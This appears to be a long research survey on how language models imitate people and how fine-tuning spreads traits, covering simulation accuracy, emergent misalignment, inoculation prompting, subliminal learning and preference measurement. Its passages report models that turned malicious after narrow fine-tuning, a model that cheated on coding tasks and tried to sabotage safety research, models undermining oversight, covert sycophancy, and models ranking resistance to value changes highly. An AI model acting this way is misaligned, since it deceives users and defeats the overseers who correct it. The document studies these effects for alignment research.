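*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a normalised accuracy of 0.85 doesn't mean the simulations agreed with people 85% of the time. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview added 14 points.

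Normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. Suppose a woman agrees with a statement nine times in ten when surveyed. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always agrees will match her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82). It predicts her better than her own earlier answer does, partly because it leaves out her occasional changes of mind. A simulation can therefore score high on accuracy for individuals even though its answers vary too little.

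The team later repeated the analysis with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Given only the interview, the new model matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than GPT-4o had, although the researchers had by then removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

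The economic games are the closest to social behaviour. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. The participants played for real money, and the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction of a participant's choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| The average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
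| Simulation given demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Simulation given the interview | 0.28 |
| Simulation given the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The participant's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

Simulations based on two-hour interviews about people's lives predicted how those people would treat other players no better than the group's average did. The simulations also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how these affect their behaviour when money or reputation is involved. An open-weight model that they fine-tuned on the participants' responses had a lower error, 0.24, but achieved it by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

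The simulated population was more uniform than the real one in other ways. When the model had only demographic facts, its survey answers varied 70% as much as the participants' did. The simulated people's attitudes were also easier to predict from their political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Giving the model both interviews and survey answers improved these figures to 87% and 0.38.

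In the original analysis, four of the five experiments had a significant effect on the participants, and the same four had one on the simulations. The sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.98, which sounds almost perfect. But one effect was 9.45 standard deviations and none of the others was above 0.90, and a single extreme value can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Without it, the correlation is about 0.75. The later analysis measured the participants' effects at 0.90 or less throughout and still found a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large, even with interviews and survey answers. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required. (Three of the paper's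 authors have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.)

### Predicting choices in experiments

Whereas Park's team mostly described people to an existing model, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained one on people's decisions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B by behavioural cloning on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, treating the participants as the demonstrators. The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, presents the result as a move from theories that each cover one kind of task towards an integrated theory of the mind.

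Centaur predicts people's choices well. Even a critical paper, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), grants that it does remarkably well on its creators' benchmark, but adds that a fine-tuned model's performance can't be interpreted without examining its training data. Other critics dispute the conclusions drawn from Centaur's good fit.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. For example, a task might have two options, one of which wins more often until the odds swap halfway through 100 trials. If a participant notices after a few losses and switches once, on trial 56, a program that always predicts the participant will repeat their previous choice would be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the program made its own choices the same way, it would never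 switch, so it lacks the ability the task was designed to measure.

Centaur showed a milder version of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it play based on its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. The ordinary Llama model predicted choices less accurately but adapted more normally. In another task, people explore more when they have many trials left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones.

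This criticism covers only three tasks, and the first used a simple learning model, rather than people, as the standard of comparison. Still, one would expect this failure from a clone, whose errors can compound when it acts on its own. The usual benchmark prevents this by basing each prediction on the participant's real history.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even if Centaur played every game as people do. It argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make their choices. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator doesn't need one. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and biologists still find it useful.

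Both positions seem right for different purposes. If a psychologist only wants to try out a new version of a familiar task, a model that reproduces people's choices may be enough. But a match between a model and a thousand people under ordinary conditions doesn't show what the model will do under new pressures. A model that shares money as people do in a laboratory game might not share when sharing interferes with a task its developers trained it to complete. To find out, researchers have to create that conflict and observe what the model does.

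Some evidence suggests that Centaur learned more than the particular tasks in its training data. Its predictions improved by 0.28 standard deviations on average on new tasks in a larger collection, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But the researchers again measured prediction from people's real histories, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about acting alone.

### Before and after post-training

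The larger collection is Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it to compare pre-trained models with the assistants and reasoning systems built from them. In almost every comparison, the pre-trained model predicted people's responses better. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but they appeared in all three model families tested and in every kind of experiment.

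The gap has also grown. In the Qwen family of open-weight models, it went from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pre-trained models kept getting better at predicting people. The comparison requires access to the model before post-training, so it leaves out the leading closed systems.

Binz and colleagues found that models name people's choices less accurately after post-training, so post-training must also change which choice a model considers most likely. Making a model more confident in the same choice would not reduce this accuracy. In the example of the stuck banknotes, 70% of cashiers return the extra note, and post-training raised the model's own rate from 70% to 98%. The 98% is a much worse forecast of real cashiers, with an average penalty of 1.19 compared with 0.61. But both versions name "return it" as the most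 likely choice, so both are right 70% of the time.

The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Pre-trained models may pick up people's habitual reasoning errors, which training for correct answers then removes. This makes the models less useful to psychologists who want a stand-in for human subjects, but most people who ask an assistant for help would prefer answers without those errors.

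Telling the models about each participant hardly helped. Binz and colleagues supplied facts such as age, education and clinical diagnoses, and the effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. A persona made much more difference in the Turing test because it only had to suggest a manner that strangers would find convincing. A participant's age and education are little help in predicting whether she will take "bunkpunk" for an English word, which is the kind of response that many of these experiments record.

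*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) examines free-form answers instead of choices. It reports that training on human preferences doesn't by itself make a model's answers more like those people write, and can make them less so. The trained models' answers were longer than people's and varied less when the same question was repeated. Fine-tuning on answers written by people moved both length and variety towards human levels, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, and made the answers harder to tell from human ones. Asking a model to write naturally, or to play an ordinary user of an internet forum, produced smaller or less consistent improvements. So training on human-written answers as well as human preferences can restore at least some of the variety lost in post-training.

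## What models take over from the behaviour they are trained to copy

Comparing a finished model with people can show how similar they are, but not which part of the training caused the similarity. To identify the cause, researchers change the examples a model learns from, keep the rest of the training the same, and look for new behaviour that the examples didn't show. In such experiments, models have begun to act maliciously after training on flawed computer code and to favour owls after training on lists of numbers.

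### Narrow examples with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

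*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model misbehave on ordinary questions, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem, even when the code was insecure but users had asked for it.

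Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model grades the answers for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Other groups use different cutoffs, so rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

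Vetter and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of advice about medicine, law or security. Each dataset had one version with sound advice and one with subtly harmful advice.

| Model | Misaligned answers after sound advice | Misaligned answers after harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 20.7–26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 16.7–27.5% |
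| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4–35.0% |

The ranges cover the three subjects. Each rate comes from about 240 answers by a single trained model, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Because the sound and harmful versions covered the same subjects, the experiment is good evidence that the harmful advice caused the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded a model's own answers when they were wrong, so the effect doesn't depend on copying someone else's words. A reward carries much less information than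 a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can still cause such a broad change because the model already represents the misaligned behaviour.

A model that talks about robbing banks might not act badly when given real work. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on the original experiment, described a more practical case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Anthropic researchers trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. Wang and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, even though it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

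### A change of character or a loss of restraint

Under the persona selection model, bad code in the training examples counts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Evans told Qureshi that an assistant that sabotages Python code but is scrupulous about everything else would have a very odd personality, and that pre-training text contains hardly any characters like it. A generally malicious character is more familiar and fits the examples equally well, so the bad code should point to a broadly bad character. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

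*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival reading in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment. If that is the whole explanation, fine-tuning removes restraints that post-training had added and allows bad behaviour that was already possible, without giving the model a new character.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had little restraint to lose. Its misalignment score started at 7%, mostly because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version, so erosion of safety training can't explain its misalignment. Safety training may still help in some cases, because under reinforcement learning the models without it became more misaligned than the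 models with it.

A different experiment supports the persona reading more directly. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and none concerned politics. When later questions used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. It could also name his mother and express his political aims. Losing restraint would not give a model these details, but a model that had identified the character could take them from its pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite a milder case, in which training on archaic names for birds led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

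Other results are harder to explain with the persona reading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also gave some misaligned answers, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Such tastes have no obvious connection to malice. The persona reading could still explain the result if the network associates odd tastes with provocative or hostile characters, but this would have been hard to predict with much confidence.

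Minegishi and colleagues, whose work Vetter and colleagues cite, explain emergent misalignment without assuming that the model takes on a character. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Training that strengthens one concept therefore also strengthens its neighbours, and data whose features lie close to toxic ones is more likely to cause emergent misalignment. This explanation may partly describe, at a lower level, the same process as taking on a character. If the people in novels and news reports who write sly code also lie and steal, pre-training could place those concepts close together for that reason.

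### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as the control in which users requested insecure code. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted part of the behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

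They then trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, stating that the model's code often had a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. The instruction therefore has to describe the unwanted behaviour in some way.

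In the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to copy people directly, using about 24,000 Reddit posts and replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Adding a request for a "very mean and disrespectful" response during training made the model's later replies less abusive and slightly more persuasive. Unrelated instructions, such as to answer in English, worked less well. A model trained only to imitate a cashier copies her two taps on the counter along with the refund. Inoculation can separate the useful behaviour from the unwanted behaviour, provided someone knows beforehand which is unwanted.

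Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. In the objective used for cloning, the push on the score of the demonstrated token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word had a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.10, and the model has much less reason to change how it answers without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. (They also found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" could make an instruction much less effective.)

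Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with an arbitrary name. They taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then trained it further on German answers. The instruction "You are Alice" kept the German from spreading to another character, Bob, but only if the model had first learned about Alice. The protection therefore depended on what the model had learned to expect. This is compatible with the persona reading, since a model learns little about a character from behaviour it already expected. But the explanation also works for languages and capital letters, where character hardly matters.

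Dubiński and colleagues show that inoculation and other common remedies can leave behind a problem that ordinary tests don't detect. They asked models the usual questions, then repeated the questions with some reminder of the training examples.

| Training | Ordinary questions | With a reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code on request | Near 0% | 7.1% | The user is preparing a class |
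| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them with poisoned fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% (three questions) | Fishing, seafood or the sea |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | The answer must be a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | 0.4% | The answer must be a Python string |

A model that gave sensible advice about making money might suggest stealing cargo when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Such a cue alone doesn't explain the misconduct, because GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers when the user was preparing a class. The results also vary between models. GPT-4o, trained on the same insecure code that users had requested as GPT-4.1 was, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the classroom setting.

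Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. They measured this with ordinary questions, and the results for 10,000 good chats suggest that a small tendency can survive far more correction than 120 examples. A model may learn when to act as a bad character without losing the ability to do so. In one version of the Hitler experiment, the training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave the name Hitler without this instruction, but did so almost every time with it. The name often appeared even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

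### A preference the examples don't show

In all these experiments, the examples contained at least an indirect sign of the trait that spread. Alex Cloud and colleagues removed such signs in an experiment on what they call subliminal learning. They taught one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers, then filtered out anything associated with owls. A second model, the student, came to prefer owls too after training on the remaining numbers.

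Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. They created the teacher by instructing the model to love owls, then collected about 30,000 examples of its numbers. After training the student on these examples, they asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, ten times each. It named the owl 25% of the time, compared with about 10% before the training. The increase is unlikely to be a general effect of training on numbers, because adding a sentence about owls to the same training examples prevented it.

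Evans told Qureshi that the effect is strongest when the teacher and student descend from the same base model, and that similar effects occur in tiny neural networks. Suppose a single weight affects how often a network names owls and writes the digit 7. Teaching the network to prefer owls raises that weight, so its number lists contain slightly more sevens. A student with the same starting weights can match the sevens by raising the same weight, and then it will also name owls more often. In a network that began from different random weights, the weight that produces sevens may not affect how often it names owls.

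A short calculation extends this to networks with many weights. Both networks start from weights $\theta_0$, and one small step of training to prefer owls moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$. Its outputs on requests for numbers then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, its weights change by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is proportional to

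$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the outputs are about. $\delta$ is the direction in which the training on owls improved fastest, so any small step with a positive component along $\delta$ makes the student do better on that training too. If the student started from different weights, its $J$ would be different and the argument would fail. The calculation covers only small steps, and it applies only loosely to Tan and colleagues' replication, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instruction.

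This is imitation of a preference in a strict sense. The student never saw the teacher choose between animals, so it couldn't copy such a choice. It imitated the numbers and, in doing so, reproduced part of the teacher's internal state. A student that watches a teacher choose owls might copy the choice without taking over whatever produced it, just as a trainee can copy a cashier's refund without caring about the customer.

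However, that state may be simpler than a liking for owls. Tan and colleagues found that a training instruction to hate owls blocked the effect, but one to love birds did not. They suspect the student had only learned to give the word "owl" more prominence. If so, it might also name the owl more often when asked for its least favourite animal, which would be easy to check.

A language model can't pick up people's unstated preferences this way, no matter how many of their lists of numbers it learns, because people don't share its starting weights. But traits can pass this way between related AI systems, and developers routinely train cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones. When they do, removing visibly bad outputs may not stop an unwanted trait from passing to the new model.

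### Stories about AI as models to copy

Most of the characters in pre-training text are people, but some are machines, many of which behave badly. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded such a goal, so the model probably drew on that writing.

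The completion is very weak evidence that the model has a real goal, because the opening words presupposed a secret and the model supplied one that suited an AI. It is better evidence that the model treats the Assistant like a machine from fiction. A useful comparison would be to give the same opening to a character described as a human cashier. If the cashier's secret were an affair or a theft, the paperclips probably came from stories about AI.

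A description of a character can change how a model behaves, even without a demonstration to copy. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although no example had shown Pangolin doing so. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents describing how it writes code while researchers are evaluating it, and the model then did what the documents described.

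Tice and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to pre-training. Marks and colleagues report that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, this is causal evidence that descriptions of AI in pre-training text can still influence an assistant after post-training. Anthropic has trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Marks and colleagues consider such stories especially useful for traits that human characters seldom need, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with working alongside many copies of oneself.

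Stories about villains don't have the same effect at every stage of training. Vetter and colleagues collected web documents about dark characters, domination and similar themes, and fine-tuned finished assistants to give those documents as answers. They also had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. With 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate, Gemma 3 27B gave these results:

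| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied and paired with questions | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written questions and answers based on them | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Training on model-written pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the villainous content mattered as well as the form. The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. This may be because a blog post is a poor answer to a question, or because text written by a model is easier for another model to learn from. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which supervised fine-tuning on human-written data has clearly caused emergent misalignment. They suggest that model-written examples may attach an existing character to the Assistant's role more efficiently than human-written ones do. Their result doesn't contradict that of Tice and colleagues,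 who added descriptions of AI before post-training had established the Assistant.

### Evidence from inside the models

Changing the training data shows how training affects behaviour, but not whether a character learned in pre-training is involved. To investigate this, researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses these numbers as a small set of active features, each with its own direction. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm or deception.

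Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 candidates, then tested the effect of each. If $h$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ the direction of a feature, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. One feature had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. It is also active when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona".

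The steering results are causal evidence that this feature influences the Assistant's behaviour. Its activity on villains' speech is a correlation, though the persona reading predicts it. The feature may also be useful as a warning sign, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Of the 126 they chose for their apparent meaning, 25 produced misalignment when strengthened. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering the three smaller models with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so steering in general was not the cause. Strengthening a feature linked to claims about being an assistant reduced Llama's misaligned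 answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

A search of a million web documents found that texts about villains, domination and abuse activated the harmful features most. This part of the evidence is correlational, because a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The documents also came from a public collection that stands in for the models' unpublished training data. Testing whether such texts help create the features would require adding or removing the texts during pre-training.

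Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a catalogue of features. Given a trait such as flattery, an automated process prompts a model to show it in some responses and avoid it in others. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding the vector for flattery made models flatter the user, and adding the vector for evil made them talk about unethical acts. The vectors also became active before responses that showed the trait. This makes them useful for monitoring, but it doesn't prove that they caused those responses.

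The researchers then added the vector for a bad trait while training on data that would normally instil it, and removed the vector afterwards. The model acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss of general ability. The effect resembles inoculation prompting, because the vector already supplies the bad trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change. The researchers could also use persona vectors to predict which examples from real conversations would make a model more prone to flattery, and training on those examples confirmed the prediction. Some of the examples were requests for romantic role-play, which don't obviously teach flattery.

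Marks and colleagues interpret such findings as evidence that the Assistant is built from the same features as other characters. Features for secrecy or sarcasm that are active when people in a text show those traits can also produce them in the Assistant. Not all the characters it draws on are human, since features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also commonly active in its conversations. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers will tend to find the evidence that supports the persona selection model and miss the rest.

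It is also hard to tell cause from correlation when a model uses emotional language. Gemini 2.5 Pro has written as if it were panicking while playing *Pokémon*, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A representation of panic might have impaired its play, or the model might have been losing and described the situation as a person would. Anthropic's interpretability team has since studied how emotion concepts function in a language model. As with persona vectors, researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

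Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, looked for the Assistant's position among these characters. They found a direction in the activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one extreme and helpful, professional human types nearby. The same axis exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Steering a model away from the Assistant's end appeared to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant, which is causal evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its behaviour. Some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models in that direction without steering, and their behaviour became less like the Assistant's as they moved.

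## Measurements of whether copied preferences are stable

Conversations that draw a model away from the Assistant's usual character may also change its preferences. Researchers can test this without retraining the model by offering it the same choice in different words, during another task, or under another persona. These tests cover two of the four kinds of instability listed in the first section, namely instability across wordings and instability across contexts and personas.

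### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a method that several later studies have adapted. They show a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it prefers, allowing only a single letter as the answer. They put the question in both orders, usually ten times each. Then they fit a utility scale to the results. Each outcome gets a mean utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. For outcomes $x$ and $y$, the gap between the means is divided by their combined spread:

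$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The normal distribution then turns $d$ into the probability of choosing $x$. A value of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

Suppose a customer overpays by ten euros and leaves. An AI shop assistant can post the money to the customer, put it in a charity box, or put it in the till. It picks the customer over charity 84% of the time, and charity over the till equally often. If the denominator is 1 for every pair, each gap is 1, so the customer is 2 above the till and the assistant should pick the customer over the till about 98% of the time. Researchers leave some pairs out of the fit and check whether the fitted model predicts them correctly.

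Suppose the assistant picks the customer over charity, charity over the till, and the till over the customer, each 67% of the time. This is a cycle, so every ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. Because the results are symmetrical, the best fit with equal spreads gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair. Someone could exploit the cycle by charging the assistant a cent for each swap until it is back at its original option. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic.

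Order effects need separate treatment because some models keep answering "A" whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. The car example supports this because the order effect appears only when the two options are close in value. The researchers also found that averaging over both orders made the fitted scales better at predicting other choices, but this is weaker evidence, since removing a bias would improve the fit whatever its cause.

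### Consistency in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively, and a single utility scale predicted their choices better. They also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, these cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

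GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also ranked outcomes similarly across seven languages, across different phrasings and labels, and when the questions contained typing errors or appeared in the middle of long software logs. This is good evidence that a large model's answers are not just reactions to phrasing.

The outcomes may have been too easy to rank, since they ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) partly addresses this problem by fitting separate scales for religions, animals, countries and policies, where the options are more alike. For seven recent models, the scales predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fit. However, the paper also reports that preferences measured this way fail to act as incentives, so a system can answer such questions consistently without working harder for the outcomes it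 ranks highly.

An explicit persona changes the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. This shows that one network can produce very different sets of preferences, and that the consistent ranking belongs to the character who answers by default. The difference isn't a fault, because the model was following instructions.

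### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and turned every question into specific scenarios. One question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching scenarios, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room and says something, and the model must choose "she" or "he" for the speaker.

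Gu and colleagues measured how much a model's probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1 went from always following one principle to always following the other, a change of 1.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. Some of the paired questions are about different things. One general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, while in its scenario the model plays Peter and chooses between two women. A person could truthfully say that most people value looks and still choose the richer woman. In another pair, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one scenario requires sacrificing two. Small samples also inflate the figures. If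 a model had no preference, and a question had ten general versions and three scenarios, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.27.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were still hypothetical, so the models' choices didn't reveal preferences in the economist's sense. In their own experiments, 20 models had to perform the task they chose. The models chose between short and long versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable. This confirms, with different materials and a different procedure, the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found.

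Some of the preferences seem human-like. The models were more likely to choose the short version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, the fitted penalty implies that a model would choose such a question over one at the reference level about one time in seven. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because a test of only a model's answers would miss the questions it avoids.

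Performing the chosen task makes the choice less hypothetical, but the model has a real stake only if it matters to the model which task it performs. Economists can rely on participants wanting money, but they can't make an equivalent assumption about language models. The experiments therefore establish regular patterns in what models choose to do, and "preference" here means only those patterns. The experiments didn't collect stated preferences, so they don't measure how far these differ from the models' choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

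### The same question inside another task

Rephrasing a question doesn't change the task it is part of, whereas people normally use models for particular tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two options as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and the researchers balanced the order of the options.

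The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, ranging from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers checked whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed statistically significantly in 37% of these comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In controls on Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, changing the wording in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) in 5%.

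The second experiment fitted utility scales to 50 outcomes. The overall order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The changes were largest for animals, human lives and the AI's own continuation, and smallest for world events such as nuclear war. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above six of these seven outcomes. In the video script it ranked it above two, and in the other three contexts above none.

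The sizes of trade-offs varied more across contexts than the rankings did. Mazeika and colleagues had used utilities to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, while any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. When the denominator is close to zero, a small change in preference can also change the ratio a lot. For example, the ratio doubles if the denominator falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

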